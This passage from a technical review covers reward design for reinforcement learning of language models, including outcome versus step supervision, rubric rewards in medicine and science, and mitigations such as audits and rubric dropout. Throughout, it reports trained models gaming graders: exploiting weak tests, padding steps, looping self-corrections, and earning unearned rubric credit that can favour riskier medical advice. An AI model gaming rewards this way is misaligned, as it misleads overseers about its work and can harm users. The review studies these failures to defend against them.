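The first term is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over right answers. If it is negative, learning the task works against accepted errors. The second term is never negative, and it grows as accepted errors become more common, so an increase in these errors can lead to further increases.

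The condition also suggests why separate errors might not spread to other problems, though Moya and colleagues don't make this argument. The directions are averages over all the problems, so if the same trick works everywhere, its contributions point the same way and add up. Unrelated bugs in different programs should pull the parameters in different directions and partly cancel, leaving little to distinguish accepted errors as a group from honest work.

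In simulations by Moya and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

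So a very small model can pick up a shortcut very quickly. But this one didn't have to discover it, because the researchers had first trained it on examples that included the shortcut. Size and training length may therefore matter mainly for whether a model finds a general trick in the first place. The extra shortcuts from OLMo-3.1 and from GPT-5-mini at higher effort would fit this explanation. A decisive experiment would plant the same flaw in all of MBPP's tests and repeat Zhang's runs with small and large models.

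### Finding the errors

Moya and colleagues prove that the record of a training run can't, in general, be used to identify wrong responses that the grader accepted, because the prompts, responses and grades would look the same if every accepted response were right. Finding these errors requires outside information, such as that provided by the renamed trains and the extra software tests.

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. These counts predicted quite well which problems would later reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The method works for mistakes the model already makes, but would probably miss a trick it first discovers at step 250 of training.

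Checks during training can catch wrong answers that the grader accepts. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to steer the updates away from accepted errors. Final correctness was 95.2%, compared with 2.2% without audits. Their auditor was always right, which is easy to arrange for a string of digits but much harder for a page of reasoning.

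## Marks for each step of a mathematical solution

A page of reasoning is easier to check one step at a time, and marks for each step can give the model feedback on where a solution went wrong. Researchers call this "process supervision", and they call feedback on the final answer alone "outcome supervision". They were comparing the two before reasoning models such as R1 existed.

### The first comparisons

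In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with worked solutions. One version learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another imitated the worked solutions, which counts as process supervision because the model learns every step. Each version then wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote on the answer or with a scorer, a second model trained to judge solutions. Human readers checked 200 solutions with right answers from each version for faulty steps.

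| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own right-answer solutions | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own right-answer solutions | Scorer trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Scorer trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Scorer trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

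With a majority vote, the two versions gave wrong answers about equally often, but the one trained on right answers had more faulty steps. One of its solutions included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the right number of face masks. The rates are rough because readers often disagreed. For the 19.8% figure, both readers found a fault in 7.9% of the solutions, and at least one reader found a fault in 31.7%.

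A scorer trained only on answers reduced faulty steps almost as much as one trained on human judgments of each step. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where wrong steps are more likely to lead to good results. Once a model had imitated human solutions, the kind of further training hardly mattered, with faulty steps in 3.7% of right answers after training on answers and 3.8% after training on step scores.

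*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions by a model based on GPT-4, usually stopping at a solution's first mistake. The researchers trained a scorer on these labels to estimate each step's chance of being correct, and multiplied those chances to score the whole solution. The scorer's top choice among many solutions was right for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, the set that became MATH-500. On more than 200 questions from newer exams, its choice among 100 solutions was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

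The two scorers were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical solutions, which their large step scorer labelled in place of humans. The scorer trained on step labels was still better. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in accuracy because they had far fewer step labels.

### When a policy trains on step scores

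Lightman and colleagues didn't train a policy on their scorer's marks, so their results don't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the scorer's errors.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained policies on the product of the step scores from an existing scorer. Across six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy averaged 10.0%, compared with 24.8% after ordinary training on answers. A 7-billion-parameter policy lost only about one point. On a set of hard problems, the scores rose quickly while the share of right answers stayed close to zero. The scorer used in training gave the resulting solutions an average of 0.51, while a different step scorer gave them 0.03. Wrong solutions with high scores tended to be longer than other wrong solutions, with more steps and stock phrases. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that a learned scorer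 only predicts whether a step is right, so a policy can game it in ways that an automatic check was meant to prevent.

Multiplying step scores also penalises a policy for correcting itself, because one bad step keeps the product low however good the later steps are. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built a scorer that allows for recovery. It estimates the chance $\alpha_t$ that step $t$ breaks valid reasoning and the chance $\beta_t$ that it repairs an earlier error. The chance that the reasoning is valid after step $t$ is then

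$$v_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,v_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(1-v_{t-1})$$

Suppose the reasoning starts out valid and a step has a 90% chance of breaking it, so $v$ falls to 0.10. If the next step has an 80% chance of repairing the error and a 5% chance of causing a new one, $v$ rises to 0.82.

### Step marks in school arithmetic

Some step checks don't need a learned scorer. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and compared its steps with the calculations in the worked solutions. The step mark was the share of steps that matched an expected calculation, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The answer mark was 1 or 0. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems, but examined the reasoning on only 45.

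| Reward | Accuracy | Share of solutions with valid reasoning | Average difference in length from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 0.22 | 6.5 steps |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 0.60 | 3.5 steps |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | not reported | not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 0.40 | 3.6 steps |

Step marks alone gave the highest accuracy and the least valid reasoning, although the paper's abstract says they improved the reasoning. The shares correspond to 10, 27 and 18 valid solutions out of 45. The gap between 10 and 27 is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the gap between 10 and 18 could be. The untrained model's share was 0.56, so even the best mixture left the reasoning about as valid as it was before training.

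This is probably largely because the check compares numbers with a reference and doesn't test whether one line follows from another. A solution can therefore contain the expected calculations and still contradict itself. GPT-4o classified the errors and often found contradictions in the long solutions that step marks produced. Checking against a reference also favours solutions that use the same method as the reference, as the ten-point rubric for the divisibility problem did.

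Marking by the proportion of right steps may also encourage padding. If repeated steps count again, a model can raise the mark for a solution with two right steps out of four from 0.50 to 0.67 by writing each right step twice. The resulting six-step solution wouldn't trigger the length penalty if the reference has four steps. Palandye and colleagues saw duplicated steps in the model trained on step marks.

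### Attaching a rubric to the steps

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (May 2026, revised November) replaces the single rubric score for a whole solution with separate marks for its steps. To see how often a single grade is wrong about individual steps, the researchers had a language model judge each step in 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model. The judging model found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct. Answer matching would reinforce those wrong steps and discourage those correct ones.

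The second figure probably overstates how much good work a single grade penalizes. The judge was told to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so it could mark a flawless calculation as correct even if it used a wrong number from the previous line.

For training, GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each problem after comparing right and wrong solutions. The rubrics list expected steps, known mistakes and optional insights, which can contribute up to 0.8, −1 and 1 to the total. The policy has to number its steps. An LLM judge decides which criteria apply to a solution and names the step that each one concerns. The algorithm adds up the marks for each step and compares the total with the totals for the same step number in the other rollouts. Every token in step $k$ of rollout $i$ then has the advantage

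$$A_{i,k}=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}+\frac{d_{i,k}-\text{mean}(d_k)}{\text{std}(d_k)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for the answer, including a small part for format, and $d_{i,k}$ is the rubric total for the step.

Suppose the policy writes solution A once, solution B once and solution D twice for the divisibility problem, each in three steps. The rubric has one criterion per step. The first covers the two counts, the second covers the overlap, and the third covers the final total. A meets all three criteria, B meets the first two, and D meets none.

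| Solution | Answer term | Step 1 total | Step 2 total | Step 3 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.73 | +2.73 | +2.73 | +3.46 |
| B | −0.58 | +0.42 | +0.42 | −1.15 |
| D | −0.58 | −1.58 | −1.58 | −1.15 |

B's two correct steps become more likely and its error becomes less likely, which a single grade for the whole solution can't do. But this depends on the rest of the group. If the policy produces three As and one B, all four get the same marks for steps 1 and 2, so the step term there is zero and B's advantage on those steps is −1.73, the same as under answer matching. The method therefore protects good steps in failed solutions mainly on problems where other rollouts get those steps wrong.

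Comparing steps across rollouts was essential. Without this normalisation, the policy kept earning marks for criteria that every rollout met, and it learned to write its whole solution as one step so that every token received all the marks. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 56.8% without normalisation, compared with 72.5% for the full method. However, the comparison is misleading when step 2 in one solution corresponds to step 3 in another. The judge can also attach a criterion to the wrong step. It agreed with human annotators on which step a criterion belonged to 80.7% of the time, and on whether the solution met the criterion 89.3% of the time.

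The whole-response rubric, which used the same criteria and judge, averaged 69.0%, and training on answers alone averaged 67.3%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the step-wise method scored 75.8%, the whole-response rubric 73.1% and answers alone 72.3%. The 8-billion-parameter model still reached 71.0% with a much smaller judge, so the method doesn't seem to need a particularly strong one.

The researchers also examined one solution to each of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME. The model trained with step-wise marks got the answer and every step right on 14. The model trained with the whole-response rubric did so on 10 of the 29 solutions that the researchers could divide into steps. A difference of four problems could easily be due to chance. Uesato and colleagues also note that a model's written steps may not reflect its internal reasoning, so pressure on those steps may change what the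 model writes without changing how it reaches the answer.

### Self-correction loops

When a rubric rewards checking, a model can satisfy it by checking its work repeatedly. On one problem about seating eight people in sixteen chairs, the model trained with the whole-response rubric corrected itself 63 times and reached the length limit before giving an answer. The model trained with step-wise marks solved the same problem in three steps.

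To measure this habit, the researchers collected 32 solutions to each AIME problem. They counted a solution as looping if it contained more than 20 self-correction phrases, restarted at step 1, or repeated a step heading, or if more than 10% of its paragraphs were duplicates.

| Model | Looping solutions | Self-correction phrases per solution | Accuracy when looping | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
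| Untrained | 56.8% | 0.9 | 25.9% | 16.1% |
| Whole-response rubric | 48.1% | 25.4 | 24.2% | 53.4% |
| Step-wise rubric | 26.5% | 14.8 | 42.5% | 52.8% |

The untrained model looped even more often by this definition, but hardly ever corrected itself. Training with the whole-response rubric therefore replaced other kinds of repetition with constant self-correction, rather than creating the looping. The model trained with the step-wise rubric looped and corrected itself less than the one trained with the whole-response rubric, though its solutions still contained about sixteen times as many correction phrases as the untrained model's.

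The paper calls the habit reward hacking. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't include a model trained on answers alone. R1-Zero also wrote "wait" and similar words many more times after training without any rubric, so some of the increase may come from reinforcement learning itself. The difference between the two rubric methods is better evidence, because both used the same criteria and judge.

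### Combining steps and answers

A weighted sum is the simplest way to combine answer marks and step marks, but GRPO partly undoes the weights. Suppose four rollouts all have the right answer and step marks of 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. Their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 whether the steps carry 90% of the weight or 10%, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight. Whenever a group's answers are all right or all wrong, only the step marks affect the advantages. This may be one reason mixtures behave unpredictably. In Palandye and colleagues' experiment, giving steps 10% of the weight led to lower accuracy than giving them none.

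Another option is to give step marks only when the answer is right. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, used this rule to train a small model on logic puzzles about people and objects. A wrong answer earned 0 and a right answer earned 0.2, rising to 1 if the reasoning fully matched. On the divisibility problem, A, B, C and D would earn 1, 0, 0.2 and 0, for advantages of +1.70, −0.73, −0.24 and −0.73. The rule discourages C's unsupported leap but gives B no credit for its sound steps. As with Ding and colleagues' reward, the effect depends on the group, so C still becomes more likely when all the other answers are wrong. Zhu and colleagues compared sets of training problems, not rewards, so their results don't show whether this rule works better than the alternatives.

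VeriGate, by contrast, uses step scores only when every answer in the group is wrong. When a group has both right and wrong answers, the policy learns only from whether each answer is right. Groups with only wrong answers are common on hard problems, since a policy with a 10% chance of solving a problem fails all eight attempts 43% of the time. The averages below are for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the six benchmarks.

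| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, always | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| Separate marks for steps, always | 21.7% |
| Separate marks for steps, only when all answers are wrong | 27.8% |

Restricting when the scores apply made much more difference than keeping them separate. The gain over grading answers alone was a modest 3.0 percentage points, and more than two-thirds of it came from one set of contest problems. (The 20% improvement in the paper's abstract is an average of relative gains.) For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the gain was 1.6 points. Agrawal and colleagues also tried adding a weighted answer mark to every step's score on every problem and found no consistent benefit.

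Their formula could still encourage padding. Each step's mark is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. If every step scores 0.8, the first step of a five-step solution gets 4 and the first step of a ten-step solution gets 8. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every mark in the group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't affect training. But extra steps raise some marks more than others, so the proof doesn't rule out padding. VeriGate limits the problem to cases where every attempt fails.

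The quality of the scorer also matters. Gan and colleagues tested several scorers under VeriGate's rule but gave each step only its own score. Training with a conventional step scorer lowered the policy's average accuracy from 59.2% to 59.0%, while training on answers reached 63.0%. Their scorer with breaks and repairs reached 65.4%, but all of its advantage over training on answers came from the AIME, where it scored 38.9% compared with 23.3%. Its average on the other five benchmarks was 0.2 points lower.

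Step-wise rubric rewards apply both answer marks and rubric marks to every problem but normalise them separately. The paper argues that this stops a rollout from raising its overall advantage by gaming the rubric, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. In a group of eight, the only rollout to earn a criterion's marks gets +2.65 on that step. If half the group has the right answer, a wrong answer gets −1, which the +2.65 easily outweighs. The separation made little difference in practice, as average accuracy fell by only 0.5 points when the researchers combined the answer and rubric marks into a single score before assigning it to the steps.

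### Steps that a logic program can check

In formal logic, a program can check whether a step is valid without a reference solution. Researchers often use Z3, a solver that determines whether statements can all be true together. To check a step, they give Z3 the premises and the step's negation. If these can't all be true together, the step follows from the premises.

A step that only repeats a premise is always valid, so the reward in *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) depends on whether a step is valid, whether it adds something new, and whether the reasoning is consistent with the final solution. *VeriLogic* (2026) gives one reward for the answer and format, and separate rewards for the paths of reasoning toward "true", "false" and "unknown". Its solver checks the formal proofs that the policy submits, but not every sentence of the reasoning around them.

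The measured gains are modest. *Rubric as Reward* trained a 3-billion-parameter model with five criteria. A program checked the answer, the format and the validity of the steps, while use of the premises and completeness required judgment. Scoring the machine-checked qualities separately worked better than combining them into a single score, and gave the best accuracy, 51.8% on 166 hard problems. This was 6.6 points, or about 11 problems, above the baseline. However, training tended to improve the qualities that a program could check while worsening those that required judgment. *Logic-Verified GRPO* gave partial credit in proportion to the validity of each step. Accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points with or without this partial credit, which mainly improved calibration.

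These checks also depend on translating ordinary language into logic correctly. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 2,000 steps and agreed with the solver's verdicts 99.7% of the time, after weighting for how the researchers had sampled the steps. This is much higher agreement than LLM judges usually reach on rubrics, but the steps came from a model that hadn't trained against the solver. A model trained against it might find sentences that get mistranslated in its favour.

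## Checklist rewards in medicine and science

Programs that check deductions or match numerical answers can't grade a reply to a patient who describes symptoms and asks what to do, because many different replies would be good and an accurate reply can still leave out something urgent. Developers often trained models on such questions using reward models that had learned people's preferences. Gunjal and colleagues objected that these reward models rely too much on surface features such as length and formatting, and that they need many human comparisons. They proposed rubrics as a middle ground between preferences and checkable answers.

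### Turning a reference answer into criteria

Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 questions in medicine and another 20,000 in science, each with a reference answer. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, using the reference answers as a guide. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table paraphrases the rubric and gives the weight Gunjal and colleagues used for each label when they added up the criteria.

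| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 units | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit at first | Important | 0.7 |
| Works out the 780 units, then notes the lower dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | Important | 0.7 |
| Says that the deficit is severe and calls for caution | Optional | 0.3 |
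| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written criteria. The looser version worked best, in which the judge used the rubric without fixed weights and gave a single score from 1 to 10. It achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% in accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, over a judge that gave the same kind of score without a rubric.

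A further experiment, which trained on some HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, helps to explain the improvement.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
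| Rubric written from reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added around 8 points, as did giving it a rubric written without one. Combining them added 12. Much of the benefit therefore came from the expert knowledge in the reference answer, so comparing a judge that had a rubric with one that had neither overstates the value of rubrics.

Another problem with the main HealthBench result is that GPT-4o-mini both assigned the training rewards and judged the test, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would have looked like an improvement. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but harder to attribute to lenient grading, because multiple-choice answers leave a judge little discretion.

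### A weak judge and a strong judge

In May 2026 Mahmoud and colleagues at the same company, Scale AI, including Gunjal, investigated whether policies exploit their judges. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model four times, in medicine and in science, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. Three reference judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses by the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

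Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous check. They then measured how much of this new credit the whole panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
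| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, nearly two-thirds of the credit the policy received from the weak judge by the end of training was credit that no reference judge would have given. The rate also rose by about 25 percentage points for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

However, the rate covers only new credit, so it can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. Once a policy stops improving, it deserves little new credit, and mistaken credit makes up a larger share. The panel's average score under the weak judge in medicine is less alarming. It rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, so the policy kept most of what it had learned.

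HealthBench scores, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, showed a similar rise and decline. The untrained model scored 21.4%. Training with the weak judge raised this to 29.3% at step 200, but the score fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (a quarter, according to the paper's text). Training with the strong judge raised the score to 31.9%, and it stayed close to that. The weak judge's own scores were still rising when training ended, so they didn't reveal the decline.

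### Credit for things the response doesn't contain

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the panel unanimously refused it. The cases fell into three groups of similar size.

- In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In one case, a response stated the required outcome but didn't draw the required distinction between two categories, and the judge gave full credit.
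- In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the response had said it. A response might recommend a treatment without the explanation that the criterion also required.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim.

The grading instructions already told the judge to give credit only when a response met every part of a criterion, so clearer instructions may not help much. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar failure in medical tasks, including some with images, and calls it "Vacuous Credit".

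The bicarbonate rubric shows how much one such error can matter. Suppose one response uses the formula and the patient's data correctly, calculates 780 units, and recommends giving all of it. It meets two criteria and scores 1.7 out of 5.3. A second response recommends 150 units, explains that the doctor should correct only part of the deficit at first, and warns about correcting too fast. It omits the calculation and scores 2.6. If the judge wrongly credits the first response for calculating the 780 units, even though it never notes the lower dose, its score rises to 2.4. Adding a sentence that says the deficit is severe and calls for caution raises the score to 2.7, so the riskier advice gets the higher reward.

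### Criteria that nobody wrote

Replacing the judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference panel of three judges compare responses from the medical model trained with the strong judge against the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel's ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model scored lower.

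| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics had mostly rewarded completeness. About 90% of their weight was on criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9% was on criteria for avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its responses nearly tripled in length.

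The obvious remedy is to add more criteria about faults, but these are harder to write well than criteria about the facts an answer should contain, because nobody can list every false or irrelevant thing a model might say. In the earlier study by Gunjal and colleagues, leaving out the pitfall criteria made no difference to the HealthBench score, perhaps because the model that wrote them couldn't predict the policy's mistakes.

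The preference for the untrained model is less clear-cut than it appears from these percentages. The judges had no question-specific rubric, but they were told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also scored factual correctness by the number of false claims, giving a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more. A response with three times as many claims will usually contain more false ones, even if each claim is just as likely to be true. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, among responses to the same question, those that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not a higher proportion of them (−0.01). More false claims are still bad for a patient, but the ratings don't show that the model's claims had become less reliable.

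The effect was also much weaker on HealthBench, where avoiding faults carries 22.5% of the rubric weight. There, judges without the rubrics preferred the untrained model in 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner on both tests, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal but attributes much of it to adding up the marks. After a 4-billion-parameter model was trained with medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6% to 32.1%, while its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. The physician-agreed criteria concern whether a response gets the main decision right, for instance by stating clearly that the patient needs emergency care. In one response, the advice to call an ambulance first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. The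 trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters.

The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to see what raised or lowered the reward. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. They then grouped related criteria and gave credit only when a response met every criterion in the group. With the wording unchanged, this recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it. Adding to each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care, raised the physicians' score further, to 36.8%. That is still far below the untrained model's 54.1%, so how marks are added up can explain only part of the loss.

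### Rubric credit for wrong answers

When a question has both a checkable answer and reasoning worth rewarding, a trainer can make rubric credit depend on the answer. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LongTraceRL* on questions that require a model to link eight facts scattered through a very long collection of documents. A model can answer such a question correctly through faulty reasoning. In one case, it correctly described someone as Moroccan-Swedish after relying on the wrong song.

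Their rubric for each question listed the people, places and things on the path to the answer, and the rubric score was the share of them that appeared in the response. A right answer earned 0.7, plus up to 0.3 for the rubric score. That left the question of how to score wrong answers.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 53.3 |
| Answers only | 53.7 |
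| Answers, with rubric credit for every response | 57.1 |
| Answers, with rubric credit only for right answers | 59.0 |

A model that gets rubric credit for wrong answers can earn up to 0.3 by copying plausible names from the documents. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model did this, because the run that gave credit to every response ended with a higher total reward but worse results. The higher total is weak evidence, since giving credit to wrong answers raises it even if the model's behavior doesn't change. The rubric score alone was lower in that run, but it should have been higher if the model had learned to list more names. Although each version had only one run, the results support withholding credit from wrong answers, but don't establish that listing names was the reason for the worse results.

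Rubric credit for every response still did much better than rewarding answers alone, so the damage was limited. Withholding it also has a drawback on hard questions, because a group with only wrong answers then gives the policy no learning signal. VeriGate made the opposite choice and used step scores only for such groups. The main difference is probably how easily a policy can earn partial credit without doing the work, which is very easy when it can earn the credit by mentioning a name.

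A rubric can include a similar gate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on questions about images and gave no credit to a response that failed an essential criterion. They also used a program rather than a judge to check every criterion with a definite value, such as a time or a position in the image. Average scores on 15 benchmarks were 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with answer checking alone. The method changed several things at once, so the gate's own contribution is unclear.

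### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can learn to target the criteria in a fixed rubric. Many criteria in RubricHub are near-copies of each other or appear in similar words on thousands of questions, so a habit that satisfies one earns credit repeatedly. Some are also very superficial. A medical rubric about a common elbow injury in children requires a brief answer that includes the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and two synonyms used twice each.

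*Rubric Dropout*, an August 2026 paper, measured the effects of checklist rewards over a long training run. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as its judge. Both GPT-4o-mini and an independent judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model on test questions from other collections. In medicine, both scores rose until about step 240, when the independent judge's score peaked at 31.2%. That score then declined while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In science, the independent judge's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

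The proposed remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. Every rollout for a question faces the same reduced rubric, so the comparison within the group stays fair, and tests always use the full rubric. If a trainer drops each criterion with probability $f$, and $u$ is how far a response's total is above the group's average, then the total on the reduced rubric has

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\,u,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

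where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is how far the response's verdict on that criterion is above the group's average. Suppose two responses are both 4 points above average, one because of a single criterion worth 4 and the other because of four criteria worth 1 each. With half the criteria dropped, both lead by 2 points on average. But the first has a standard deviation of 2 and loses its whole lead half the time, while the second has a standard deviation of 1 and loses its whole lead only one time in 16. Training should therefore reinforce broad improvement more steadily than a trick that satisfies one criterion. The paper presents this as an intuition, not as a proven mechanism.

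The table gives the independent judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 and the best score the ordinary run reached at any point.

| Subject and model size | Ordinary run, best | Ordinary run, late | 30% dropped, late | 50% dropped, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
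| Science, 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gain was 7.0 points, for the 8-billion-parameter model in science. The medical gains are too small to be sure of because nearly every figure comes from a single run. Only the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped was run twice. It averaged 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, and the second score is no better than the ordinary run's.

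Dropout also slows the decline without preventing it. In every row, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a higher score than dropout gave late in training. But a trainer who has only the cheap judge can't identify that point, and the independent judge costs about twenty times as much per response. Dropout adds no judging cost, so it is most useful to someone who can't afford regular independent checks.

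When several criteria reward the same habit, dropping one leaves the others to reward it. If three criteria overlap and the dropout rate is 50%, all three are dropped only one time in eight. The paper also tested dropping similar criteria together, which raised the independent score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain is relative to the weaker of the two repeated medical runs, and there is no gain over the stronger one.

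### Whether the reference judges are right

All these studies detect exploitation by comparing one language model's judgments with another's. The reference judges may be biased too, and the training judge may be right when they reject a credit it gave. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their panel as a stronger reference rather than the truth. They defend it by noting that its members come from different companies and that a rejection counts only if it is unanimous. They also compared the judges with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each subject. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails, out of 100.

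| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

These figures favor the panel over the weak judge, though by only 4 to 6 points. They give little reason to trust the panel over the strong judge, which agreed with the experts about as well. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credit that the panel rejected under the strong judge may therefore have been deserved. The exploitation rates are lower bounds, as Mahmoud and colleagues call them, only if the panel's unanimous rejections are almost always right. The experts had also labelled responses by older GPT-4 models, so the test doesn't show how well the panel judges responses from a policy trained to score well with a judge.

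Experts disagree with each other, which limits how closely a grader can agree with them. HealthBench includes a set of responses that several physicians judged by the same criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-31B, an open model, matched individual physicians' verdicts with a macro-F1 of 69.8, while the physicians matched each other with 67.2. *Health-SCORE* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4.1, the usual HealthBench judge, matched or exceeded the average physician's agreement in five of seven themes. So when judging whether a response meets a criterion, a good model can agree with physicians about as well as another physician would.

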